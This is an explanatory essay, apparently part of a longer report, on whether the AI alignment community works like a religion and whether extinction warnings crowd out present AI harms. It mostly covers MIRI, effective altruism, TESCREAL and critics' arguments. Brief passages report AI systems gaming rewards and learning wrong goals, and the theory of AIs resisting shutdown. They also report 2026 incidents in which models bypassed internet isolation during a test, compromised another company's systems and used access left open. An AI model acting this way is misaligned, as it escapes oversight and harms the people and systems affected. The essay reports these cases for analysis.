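# Is the AI Alignment Movement Like a Religion, and Does Talk of Extinction Crowd Out Present Harms?

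## Who is being criticised, and what are the two criticisms?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend, and the research on that problem. Some of the people who work on it think that failure could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, campaigners, funders and writers who work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It is small, though growing. Roughly 1,100 people worked in the field full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. For its size, the community has a lot of influence on the companies that build AI and, lately, on governments.

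Critics make two complaints about this community. One is that it works like a religion, with prophets, scripture and an end of the world. The other is that its warnings draw attention, money and law away from harms AI already causes. Critics often make both complaints together, but they are different claims and need different evidence.

### Why anyone expects a catastrophe

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarise the usual argument. As AI systems become more capable, they also become more agentic, which means better at taking long sequences of actions towards a distant goal without human supervision. Their goals may conflict with what is good for people. Money, computing power and other resources are useful for any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this idea well known as "instrumental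 convergence". A system would also resist being switched off, because it could not pursue its goal once it was off.

People can correct a weak system that behaves like this, but they might fail to correct one that plans, persuades and writes software better than they do. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

The step about mismatched goals has some experimental support, on a small scale. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained on a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a subtler failure in 2022. They trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a level.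 When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the far end. It had learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Much of the disagreement about the danger of human extinction is over how far such results apply to stronger systems.

More recent incidents have not ended that disagreement. In July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity test and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall found that safety researchers saw this as an early sign of worse to come, while security specialists saw it as a faster version of an old problem. One specialist, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, thought better security practice was a more attainable place to start, though he granted that alignment is the harder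 problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its emphasis in explaining similar incidents of its own. In July it attributed them mainly to operational failures. In September it added that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to use access its staff had left open.

### From MIRI to the AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom TIME describes as a decision theorist, founded the community's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had decided that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to it. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It now holds that extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence,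 that its own efforts to prevent this have failed so far, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

From 2006 Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. In 2009 he started the forum LessWrong, which grew out of those posts, and its community became known as the Rationalists. A profile in the newspaper DT Next calls Rationalism a loosely organised movement, "or a religion, depending on whom you ask".

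Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good, took shape in the same years and overlapped with the Rationalists from early on. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, grew out of EA and explains much of why these people give extinction such high priority. In this view, extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it also rules out all the generations who might have followed, so even a modest reduction in the risk can outweigh a great deal of good done today.

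The academic side of the community developed at Oxford, where Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a far wider public and became standard reading for newcomers.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues sketch what happens to such a newcomer. A computer science student with ethical worries joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have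 merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing and judging knowledge. Funding helped this community develop, including large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed to effective altruist and longtermist causes in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved within the year when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community easily survived.

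Some of the ties between this community and the leading AI companies go back to the companies' beginnings:

- **DeepMind.** Yudkowsky introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, according to DT Next. Thiel became the first major backer, and Google bought the company in 2014.
- **OpenAI.** Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with a role that was "critical in the decision" to start it, as Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also records.
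- **Anthropic.** Former OpenAI researchers, many of them with EA ties, founded it because they thought OpenAI too careless about safety. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* counts among the early backers Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the EA grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

People still move from grant-makers to AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character.

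A community that fears superintelligence helped start the companies trying to build it, and many of its members now work there. This causes a good deal of bitterness within the community. Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist writer, told Religion News Service of parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". Members also quarrel over theory, including between the camps that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named "orthodox" and "reform" in 2022.

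The fear has also spread well beyond the people who started it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included two co-founders of OpenAI, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind and a former prime minister of Nepal. Also in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google so that he could talk more freely about the dangers. Hinton came to this worry through decades of work in computer science, so a criticism that fits a LessWrong regular may not fit him.

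### The AI ethics community

A second group of researchers and advocates, the AI ethics community, works mainly on present harms, which are those that AI already causes or will predictably cause soon. Its subjects include bias, surveillance, labour and accountability.

In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph of the face. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women in up to about 35% of cases, and lighter-skinned men in under 1%. A product that uses such a program will also misclassify darker-skinned women more often. Companies have also trained image generators on artists' work without asking for consent, and these systems can compete with the same artists for commissions.

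In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to see a social arrangement that has built old inequalities into software and scaled them up. The two communities are also divided over the word "alignment", because the ethics community wants to know whose values a system is supposed to align with.

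The two groups also mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics, and only 609 as a mixture. About 83% of co-author links joined researchers in the same category. They sorted the papers by keyword, which may slightly exaggerate the gap where the two groups use different words for the same thing. Still, the groups are plainly separate research communities of similar size at those conferences.

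Taken literally, "AI safety" should cover any harm from AI, including biased software, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people should use the term that way. In practice, many safety researchers and organisations use it only for catastrophic harms, and this report uses "AI safety community" in that narrower sense.

### Two claims that critics run together

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead who stayed, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Within days, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk, were saying that AI development should slow down, and much hostile commentary followed.

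The first criticism is that the alignment movement resembles a religion. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to this milieu, coined the label TESCREAL with Gebru for a bundle of ideologies behind the AI race, and calls that bundle a "secular religion". The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built faster, has written of an "apocalypse cult". Torres and Andreessen agree on almost nothing else, and Torres counts accelerationists like Andreessen as members of the same faith. One could test the claim by looking at how the community's members form their beliefs, whom they defer to, and how they treat people who change their minds.

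The second criticism is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The science writer Philip Ball titled a 2026 column *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) directs readers instead to damage in health care, education and war. Roytburg and Miller state the academic version, that concern with existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mostly on marginalised people.

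This distraction hypothesis is empirical but hard to test. The claim is that present harms receive less attention and fewer resources than they would have without the concern about extinction. Counting headlines about extinction cannot establish that. A rise in spending on present harms would not refute it either, because spending might otherwise have risen faster. Alarm about extinction could also make people more worried about AI in general, which would draw more attention to present harms. The effect could differ between public attention, research money and law.

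The two criticisms blend easily, as they do in Lennard's (2026) *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She writes of "millenarian narratives" and "theological overtones", and also calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Her examples of neglected problems are data centres and AI in warfare. Her complaint about data centres does not depend on the religious language or, as she says herself, on what the executives believe. Her targets are mostly chief executives, and what she says of them does not automatically apply to MIRI, which wants their companies to stop.

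All four combinations of the two claims are possible:

| | Warnings of extinction crowd out present harms | Warnings of extinction do not crowd out present harms |
|---|---|---|
| **The community works like a religion** | A devout movement wins the ear of ministers, who drop a bill on biased hiring software to deal with superintelligence. | A devout movement talks mostly to itself, or its alarm makes voters want stricter rules for all AI. |
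| **The community does not work like a religion** | An ordinary research field, with ordinary arguments, wins grants that would have gone to work on bias. | An ordinary research field finds its own donors and grows alongside the study of bias. |

The danger could be real or imaginary in any of the four cells. Whether a future system escapes human control depends on its abilities, its goals and the safeguards around it, not on the habits of the people who worry about it or how much newspaper coverage they get. Their habits may affect how far an outsider should trust their word, but that is a separate and harder question.

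Proving that the danger is real would not refute the criticisms either. A group can be right about a catastrophe and still treat its dissenters like heretics. Its warnings can be correct and still keep the victims of a biased program from being heard in parliament. Giving the danger priority may be justified if it is real, but those victims would still lose out.

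## In what sense could belief in AI catastrophe be religious?

A scholar of religion, a historian of ideas and an angry investor can all call the fear of AI catastrophe religious and mean different things by it.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, compared popular books about robots and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian writings on the end of the world, and found much the same structure in both. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he thought the promises in these books mattered to public debate "whether or not they are plausible". The comparison could be sound even if all the promises came true, though in *Engineering Prophecies* Geraci also asks why anyone should believe them when no earlier apocalypse has arrived.

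The historical claim is that ideas about AI descend from religious ones. Arc's *The deep spiritual history of AI* presents AI as "the latest expression of a longstanding Western religious imagination". The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* places it in what the historian David Noble called "the religion of technology", a long tradition of hoping that machines would free people from their bodies. This claim needs evidence of who read whom, who paid whom and which groups people belonged to. Resemblance is not enough, because people who fear death may arrive at similar hopes independently.

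When an investor calls belief in AI catastrophe religious, it is usually an insult. In 2026, on the day someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, Marc Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence. He added a photograph of Charles Manson, Religion News Service reported. Yudkowsky condemned the attack, as did nearly everyone in the AI safety community. Calling a group a cult in this sense means accusing its leader of controlling the members and holding the leader responsible for what they do. A few small groups on the edges of the Rationalist scene have been seriously accused of this, but comparing beliefs or tracing where ideas came from could not prove it, because the accusation is about conduct.

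### Two ways to define a religion

Some definitions of religion are based on what people believe. The Victorian anthropologist E. B. Tylor proposed belief in spiritual beings as the minimum, and others have added salvation or a life after death.

Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, easily meets this standard. As Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Levandowski registered a church called Way of the Future with the US tax authorities, for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021 and announced a revival in 2023 with, he said, a couple of thousand people.

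Someone who fears that superintelligence will kill everyone doesn't meet the standard so easily. The machine would be a physical object that engineers built and could have chosen not to build, and people who fear it do not pray to it. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, accuses Yudkowsky of a "very modern fear of a techno-deity", but the power to kill everyone is not enough to make something a god, since a large asteroid could have that power too.

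Other definitions are functional, based on what beliefs and practices do for people. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, emphasised how religion binds its followers into a moral community. The charge has more support under these definitions, which also cover meaning and ritual. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, left the faith, and has said that transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, then filled "a religion-shaped hole". Many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income to charity, the same share as a Christian tithe. Rationalists have shared texts, a shared vocabulary and a busy social life.

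Definitions of religion by function are too broad. The sociologist Carolyn Chen argued in *Work Pray Code* (2022) that, for many people in Silicon Valley, work now does what a church once did. Ozy Brennan makes the same point against Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, writing "I'm all for religion" if a community working together for a better world is enough to qualify.

A functional definition of religion also applies to a community rather than a belief. Hinton can expect a catastrophe without going to Rationalist parties, and someone who goes to them for the company can think a catastrophe unlikely.

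American judges, unlike scholars, have to decide what counts as a religion, because the US constitution treats religion differently from other kinds of belief. Isaac Barnes May, who trained in both law and religious studies, applies the judges' tests to effective altruism and Rationalism in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, and concludes that both are religious by legal standards. May relies mainly on *Malnak v. Yogi*, a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation, in which Judge Arlin Adams asked whether a belief system addresses fundamental questions, offers comprehensive answers, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy.

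May's main evidence on fundamental questions is the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer program running in another world. Some effective altruists take this idea seriously, and Elon Musk takes it very seriously. But the usual argument for AI catastrophe doesn't include it, and a hostile superintelligence would be just as dangerous to us in a simulated world as in a real one.

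May again cites the simulation hypothesis as evidence of comprehensiveness, along with a canon of books that includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. May finds outward signs the hardest part of the test to satisfy. The movement has giving pledges, student recruitment and an interest in cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later), but it has no trained clergy.

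Even if belief in AI catastrophe clearly met the legal standard for religion, that would prove less than it seems to, because the standard is generous. In *United States v. Seeger*, the Supreme Court accepted conscientious objectors whose beliefs fill the place of a traditional God, and it counted agnostics and atheists as religious objectors. The Court later described Henry David Thoreau's rejection of society as "philosophical and personal rather than religious", and an effective altruist could reasonably describe their own beliefs the same way.

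### The promise of paradise

Geraci's comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) is more exact than any of these definitions because it concerns one kind of religion, early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. In Geraci's account, apocalyptic believers feel alienated from the world as it is, long for God to establish a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies.

"Apocalypse" now usually means a disaster. Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the Greek word means an unveiling, and that the ancient apocalypses were accounts of divine revelation. They were also hopeful. In ThePrint's extract from a later book, Geraci traces the true apocalyptic texts to the periods of Greek and Roman rule over Israel. Their readers believed that good and evil were at war, that they were suffering on the good side,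 and that God would soon win and they would share in the victory.

Geraci's modern examples are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google. Both wrote bestselling forecasts in which computing power grows exponentially until machines far surpass people. Kurzweil popularized the term "Singularity" for this moment.

Alienation is easy to find in their books. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about death. Geraci thinks this complaint rests on a sharp division between mind and body, in which the mind matters and the body holds it back.

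For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new world is cyberspace, where superintelligent machines and human minds live together and gradually turn the universe into a vast thinking computer. Moravec calls this process a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil describes it as the universe waking up. Neither thinks people have much choice about it. Kurzweil derives the outcome from a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which plays the role that God's plan played in the older texts.

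New bodies come from uploading, the copying of a mind from a brain into a machine. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern rather than a particular lump of matter, so a good enough copy would still be that person. Uploaded people could not die of old age, and they would not always need a physical body. In a virtual world, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". The dead might also return as detailed simulations.

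All three elements fit, and Kurzweil makes little effort to hide them. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. *The future of the religious past* (2026), an anthropological essay in The Immanent Frame, reports an interview with a programmer who went further and said, "I will become a god!" Some of the writers Geraci studied disagreed. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

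### The warning of extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, make a very different forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems by training and do not understand what results, so nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers want. They conclude that everyone will die if any company builds one with present methods.

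Yudkowsky is certainly discontented with human mortality. Brennan, a friend of many people in this scene, told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Torres's Truthdig essay *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes a conversation in which Yudkowsky wonders whether humans in their present form are "too sad in some ways". But the book's argument does not depend on this discontent, and a reader who was happy to grow old and die at eighty could accept every step of it.

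He and Soares also hope for a new world in which humanity's descendants "fill the stars with fun and wonder". A footnote in a 2024 MIRI report said that it would be tragic if people never built smarter-than-human systems, though they would first have to learn to do it safely.

Kurzweil expects paradise to arrive whatever anyone does. Soares and Yudkowsky also describe a paradise, but they do not predict it. Soares puts the chance that superintelligence would kill us all above 95%, and Yudkowsky has given 99.5%. Their paradise would require governments to stop the AI companies, and then someone to solve the alignment problem, which they think nobody is close to solving.

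The new bodies are part of the same hope. Yudkowsky has imagined a happy future of "beings of light having lots of fun" inside a computer powered by the sun, but he expects people to die without getting new bodies.

In the ancient apocalypses, the wicked perished and the righteous entered the kingdom. In the extinction scenario, everyone dies, including those who warned of it, like Yudkowsky. Geraci's analysis therefore fits what these two men hope for much better than what they warn about, and it hardly applies to someone like Hinton.

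Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, connects religious prophecies of the end with warnings about AI in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. Both tend to be conditional. Believers may escape the end if they keep the faith, and humanity may escape it if we give AI the right values. The likeness is real, but many ordinary warnings share it, such as a doctor telling a patient to stop smoking.

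### Anxiety, death and worldviews

The anthropologist Beth Singler argues, in an essay that Geraci and Robinson introduce, that hope and fear about AI are both rooted in anxiety. On this view, people who long to upload their minds and people who dread extinction are both responding to the fragility of human life. This explanation fits warnings of AI catastrophe better than Geraci's three elements do, because a prophecy can count as apocalyptic even if it ends badly. It also makes "apocalyptic" less distinctive, since people who work on pandemics are anxious too. In a 2024 article with "Algorithmic Forms of the Religious Life" in its subtitle, Singler examines how popular discussion treats the question of whether AI will create a religion.

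Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, wrote *Tech Agnostic* about technology as a religion. Like Singler, he argues that people developed religious patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future, and that engineers who no longer believe in God fall back on them without noticing.

One of Epstein's main examples is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wants to have come into existence as early as possible. To encourage this, it tortures simulated copies of everyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it. Epstein aptly calls this "AI hell".

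Epstein goes too far in treating the Basilisk as a belief community larger and more influential than Levandowski's church. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and said it had caused some readers psychological harm, which shows that a few people took it seriously enough to be frightened, but not that they formed a religious community. The Basilisk is also poor evidence that the extinction warning is religious, because a believer in it should hurry to build superintelligence, while Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop.

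The journalist Sigal Samuel has made two different claims in two essays for Vox. One, from 2023, described Silicon Valley's vision for AI as repackaged religion. As excerpted by Christianity Today, it summarizes the creed as a bet: time may be short, something might save us, and the stakes are so high that we should bet everything on it. The same excerpt quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who suspected that much of the enthusiasm for human-level AI came from "misplaced religious impulses".

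The later essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, is about Yudkowsky and Soares. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, found their case persuasive while reading it. The opposing case, that AI is a normal technology to which society will adapt, was persuasive too. Samuel could not hold both in mind at once, much as one cannot see the duck and the rabbit at the same time in the drawing that resembles both, and concluded that they were worldviews rather than arguments. A worldview in this sense is a set of basic assumptions, ways of reading evidence, predictions and values that support one another.

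This is a fair warning to readers, but it doesn't amount to calling the belief religious. Samuel says that people who think AI is a normal technology have a worldview too. The essay gives readers a reason to examine each part of both worldviews, including parts that are hard to see from outside, such as Yudkowsky's wish to colonise the galaxies. He told Samuel that superintelligence is the only thing "our species can bet on" to get there.

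### TESCREAL

Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the collection that Geraci and Robinson introduced, complains that Geraci's analysis leaves out race and colonialism. Gebru and Torres put race at the centre of theirs. Their acronym, from 2023, stands for seven ideologies, in roughly the order in which they appeared:

| Ideology | Central idea | Associated people |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to live much longer and gain new abilities. | Julian Huxley, a biologist, who popularised the word in 1957 |
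| Extropianism | People should settle space and become, or create, many kinds of posthuman mind. | A circle of enthusiasts in the late 1980s and 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | The Singularity is coming, and people should help to bring it about. | Yudkowsky, in 2000 |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with their technology and spread through the cosmos. | Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better. | Yudkowsky and the users of LessWrong |
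| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good. | Peter Singer and William MacAskill, philosophers |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority. | MacAskill and Bostrom |

Gebru and Torres blame this bundle for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the values behind that race to eugenics, the movement that sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.

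Gebru and Torres trace the descent through two waves of eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. First-wave eugenicists tried to shape whole populations through breeding. The second wave, which began later in the twentieth century, relies on genetic technology and parents' choices, and Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in it. They also argue that the prejudices of the first wave persisted in the second. The abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, lists racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism.

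Huxley is a solid link between transhumanism and eugenics, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" and was an outspoken eugenicist. Whether a group today shares his attitudes as well as his word has to be checked case by case. Torres has some evidence against Yudkowsky, who once wondered whether it would be ethical to have an ordinary child when "transhuman children" were possible, and compared it to deliberately having a "very crippled child". That comparison plainly ranks lives by ability, but it is weaker evidence about the attitudes of an effective altruist who buys malaria nets.

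Torres calls the bundle a secular religion because it promises immortality, an end to suffering, and a heaven "in the literal heavens". The Singularity reminds Torres of the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. Visions of AI apocalypse recall the last judgement, and cryonics offers a kind of resurrection.

Torres groups people who fear AI catastrophe with people who want to develop AI faster. The two sides disagree about timing, since many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is. But according to Torres, both want posthuman beings to spread across the galaxies, and both imagine futures in which ordinary humans are sidelined and then disappear. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get "godlike things" that care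 about each other and have fun. Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice we face.

Torres nevertheless agrees with much of the forecast. Torres writes that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, though nobody is close to building one. Torres thinks controlling one is impossible in principle and wants a permanent ban. So the leading proponent of the "secular religion" charge accepts the conditional warning in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and favors a stricter policy than they do.

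### The accelerationists' creed

The religious reading fits some accelerationists fairly well. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared in the early 2020s as a reply to effective altruism, with a name that mocks it. An early e/acc website disclaimed any affinity for "biological humans" and promised "to preserve the light of technocapital".

The political scientist Henry Farrell described the quarrel in The Economist in 2023 as a schism between two sects, one worshipping progress and the other terrified of godlike machines. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of that year and likened it to the Nicene Creed. The manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with Based Beff Jezos, the online persona of the former Google engineer Guillaume Verdon, who has called effective accelerationism a "meta-religion". A few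 months before publishing the manifesto, Andreessen had dismissed people worried about AI risk as a cult.

Some of this is a joke, and people who name a saint after an internet pun on Amazon's founder are not asking for the reverence that Kurzweil does. But Andreessen's manifesto promises a glorious future in the stars, as the apocalyptic authors Geraci describes do, and it equates slowing AI with murder. Its promise of paradise is closer to Kurzweil's than anything in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is.

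### Objections to TESCREAL, and Torres's answers

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands in the history of AI that do not suit its argument. One such strand dates from 1956, when the scientists who met at Dartmouth College to found the field already hoped that machines could imitate every feature of intelligence, decades before extropianism began. Lazar also said that few scholars have seriously engaged with TESCREAL because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them.

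Torres replied that the concept is still fairly new and that its use is growing. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset by a movement so powerful, dangerous and often racist. This may excuse the tone, but it doesn't address the complaint that the history is selective, and growing use doesn't show that the term is accurate.

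Brennan thinks it is dishonest to use the acronym to lump together people with such different expectations of AI. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in the AI safety community expect it either to kill everyone or to let us "live as immortal superbeings". Not everyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies accepts the rest, either. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

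Torres answers that the final goal is the same. This fits Yudkowsky and Verdon fairly well, since both look forward to minds that are no longer human, but it doesn't fit a safety researcher who just wants their grandchildren to be alive in 2080. Even two people who share a distant goal can disagree completely about what a government should do this year if one of them thinks the next step will kill everyone.

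Brennan does see some use in the concept. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both sides accept elections, free speech and equal laws. Outsiders to Silicon Valley can likewise notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that descendants of humanity should settle the stars. Brennan compares the two camps to rival kinds of Lutherans, who dislike each other most because they are so alike. But Brennan rejects the inference that because a debate rests on shared assumptions, everyone in it holds a single creed.

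Fear of AI catastrophe may not require longtermist assumptions. Brennan points out that someone who thinks AI might drive us extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. They disagree about facts, which has little to do with longtermism.

### Which links are documented?

Some ties between the prophets of paradise and those who warn of extinction are documented. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that superhuman intelligence would arrive within about thirty years and end ordinary human history. Farrell reports that the essay deeply influenced Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2000 that the Singularity was good and that people should help make it happen. Peter Thiel, the early backer of DeepMind, also funded Yudkowsky's institute and launched the Singularity Summit conferences with him. Kurzweil spoke at the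 conferences, as did Bostrom, who like Yudkowsky now warns of extinction.

The podcast episode *The AI Doomers* traces the movement's origins further back, to the extropians of the 1980s. The movement also influenced AI companies, as Yudkowsky's influence on Altman shows. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who fear AI have so far only sped up its development. These links support Gebru and Torres's claim that the ideologies on their list overlap and have affected the race to build AGI, but they do not show that the ideologies caused it. Money, scientific ambition and competition between companies would also be causes.

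The link to Christianity is less certain. Geraci argues that Western authors, including those who reject God, absorbed apocalyptic ideas from the culture around them. He compares them with Japanese writers on robots, who had a different religious background and told a different story. Shinto attributes spiritual power to both natural and man-made objects, and priests in Japan performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot settle the matter because it covers only two countries, which differ in many other ways.

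For other parallels, the critics' evidence shows only a resemblance. Nobody has shown that cryonics comes from the Christian resurrection, that Roko took the Basilisk from the idea of hell, or that the Singularity comes from the Rapture. The tenth that effective altruists pledge could well come from the tithe, since the figure is the same and most people in Christian countries have heard of tithing. But May notes the match without showing that anyone borrowed it.

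### The charge in 2026

Several writers repeated the religious charge in 2026, and some of the fiercest directed it at people other than those who warn of extinction. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) begins with Musk, whose company SpaceX had just made him the world's first trillionaire. SpaceX had pitched itself to investors partly on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. Maréchal describes a "cult of AI" whose members believe in all-knowing machines, expect to upload their minds, and welcome a posthuman "worthy successor" to our species.

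Maréchal argues that billionaires who hold these beliefs are using their wealth to replace democracy with their own rule and to make human labour unnecessary. She uses "cult" to mean a strange set of beliefs held by people who control a great deal of money, rather than a closed group that controls its members. MIRI is hardly part of the project she describes. But she also uses the TESCREAL list, which includes Rationalism and effective altruism, so her use of "cult" also covers people who oppose what she opposes.

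Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, also criticizes Musk, using an example that doesn't involve extinction. Musk predicted that money would not matter in 2036. Kahn first took this for an economic forecast, then decided it was a religious vision like the lion lying down with the lamb.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) discusses the "doomers" and sets out six stages found in most stories of a catastrophic end. The world is in a bad state, a prophet warns of what is coming, and a time of suffering follows. Then humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power steps in, and a perfect age begins. In Thelot's AI version, our bodies and minds are flawed, and technology promises to free us from them. Before that happens, AI takes people's jobs, and a misaligned superintelligence threatens to kill everyone. A few researchers solve the alignment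 problem in time, and we live forever as digital minds.

It is hard to find anyone who believes this whole story. The flawed bodies and the digital paradise come from Kurzweil and Moravec, and the threat of extinction comes from Yudkowsky, who does not expect anyone to solve the problem in time. The stages are also general enough to fit real dangers. Thelot illustrates the rescue with scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, and astronomers do track asteroids.

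Thelot's best question is who gets saved. In this account, the main visionaries are Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Kurzweil, who offer salvation to people rich enough to buy it, while existing systems misidentify Black faces and screen out disabled job applicants. That criticism applies to those who build and sell AI, but not to someone who only says that AI will kill rich and poor alike.

Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, applies the TESCREAL argument to warnings of AI catastrophe from chief executives, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and from former employees who have spoken out as whistleblowers. In the essay's subtitle, Wallens accuses tech industrialists of using claims of a rogue AI apocalypse to conceal reactionary aims. An executive who sells AI may have something to conceal, but the accusation is harder to apply to Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic to warn people about it.

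## Who holds authority in the community, and have groups within it become cults?

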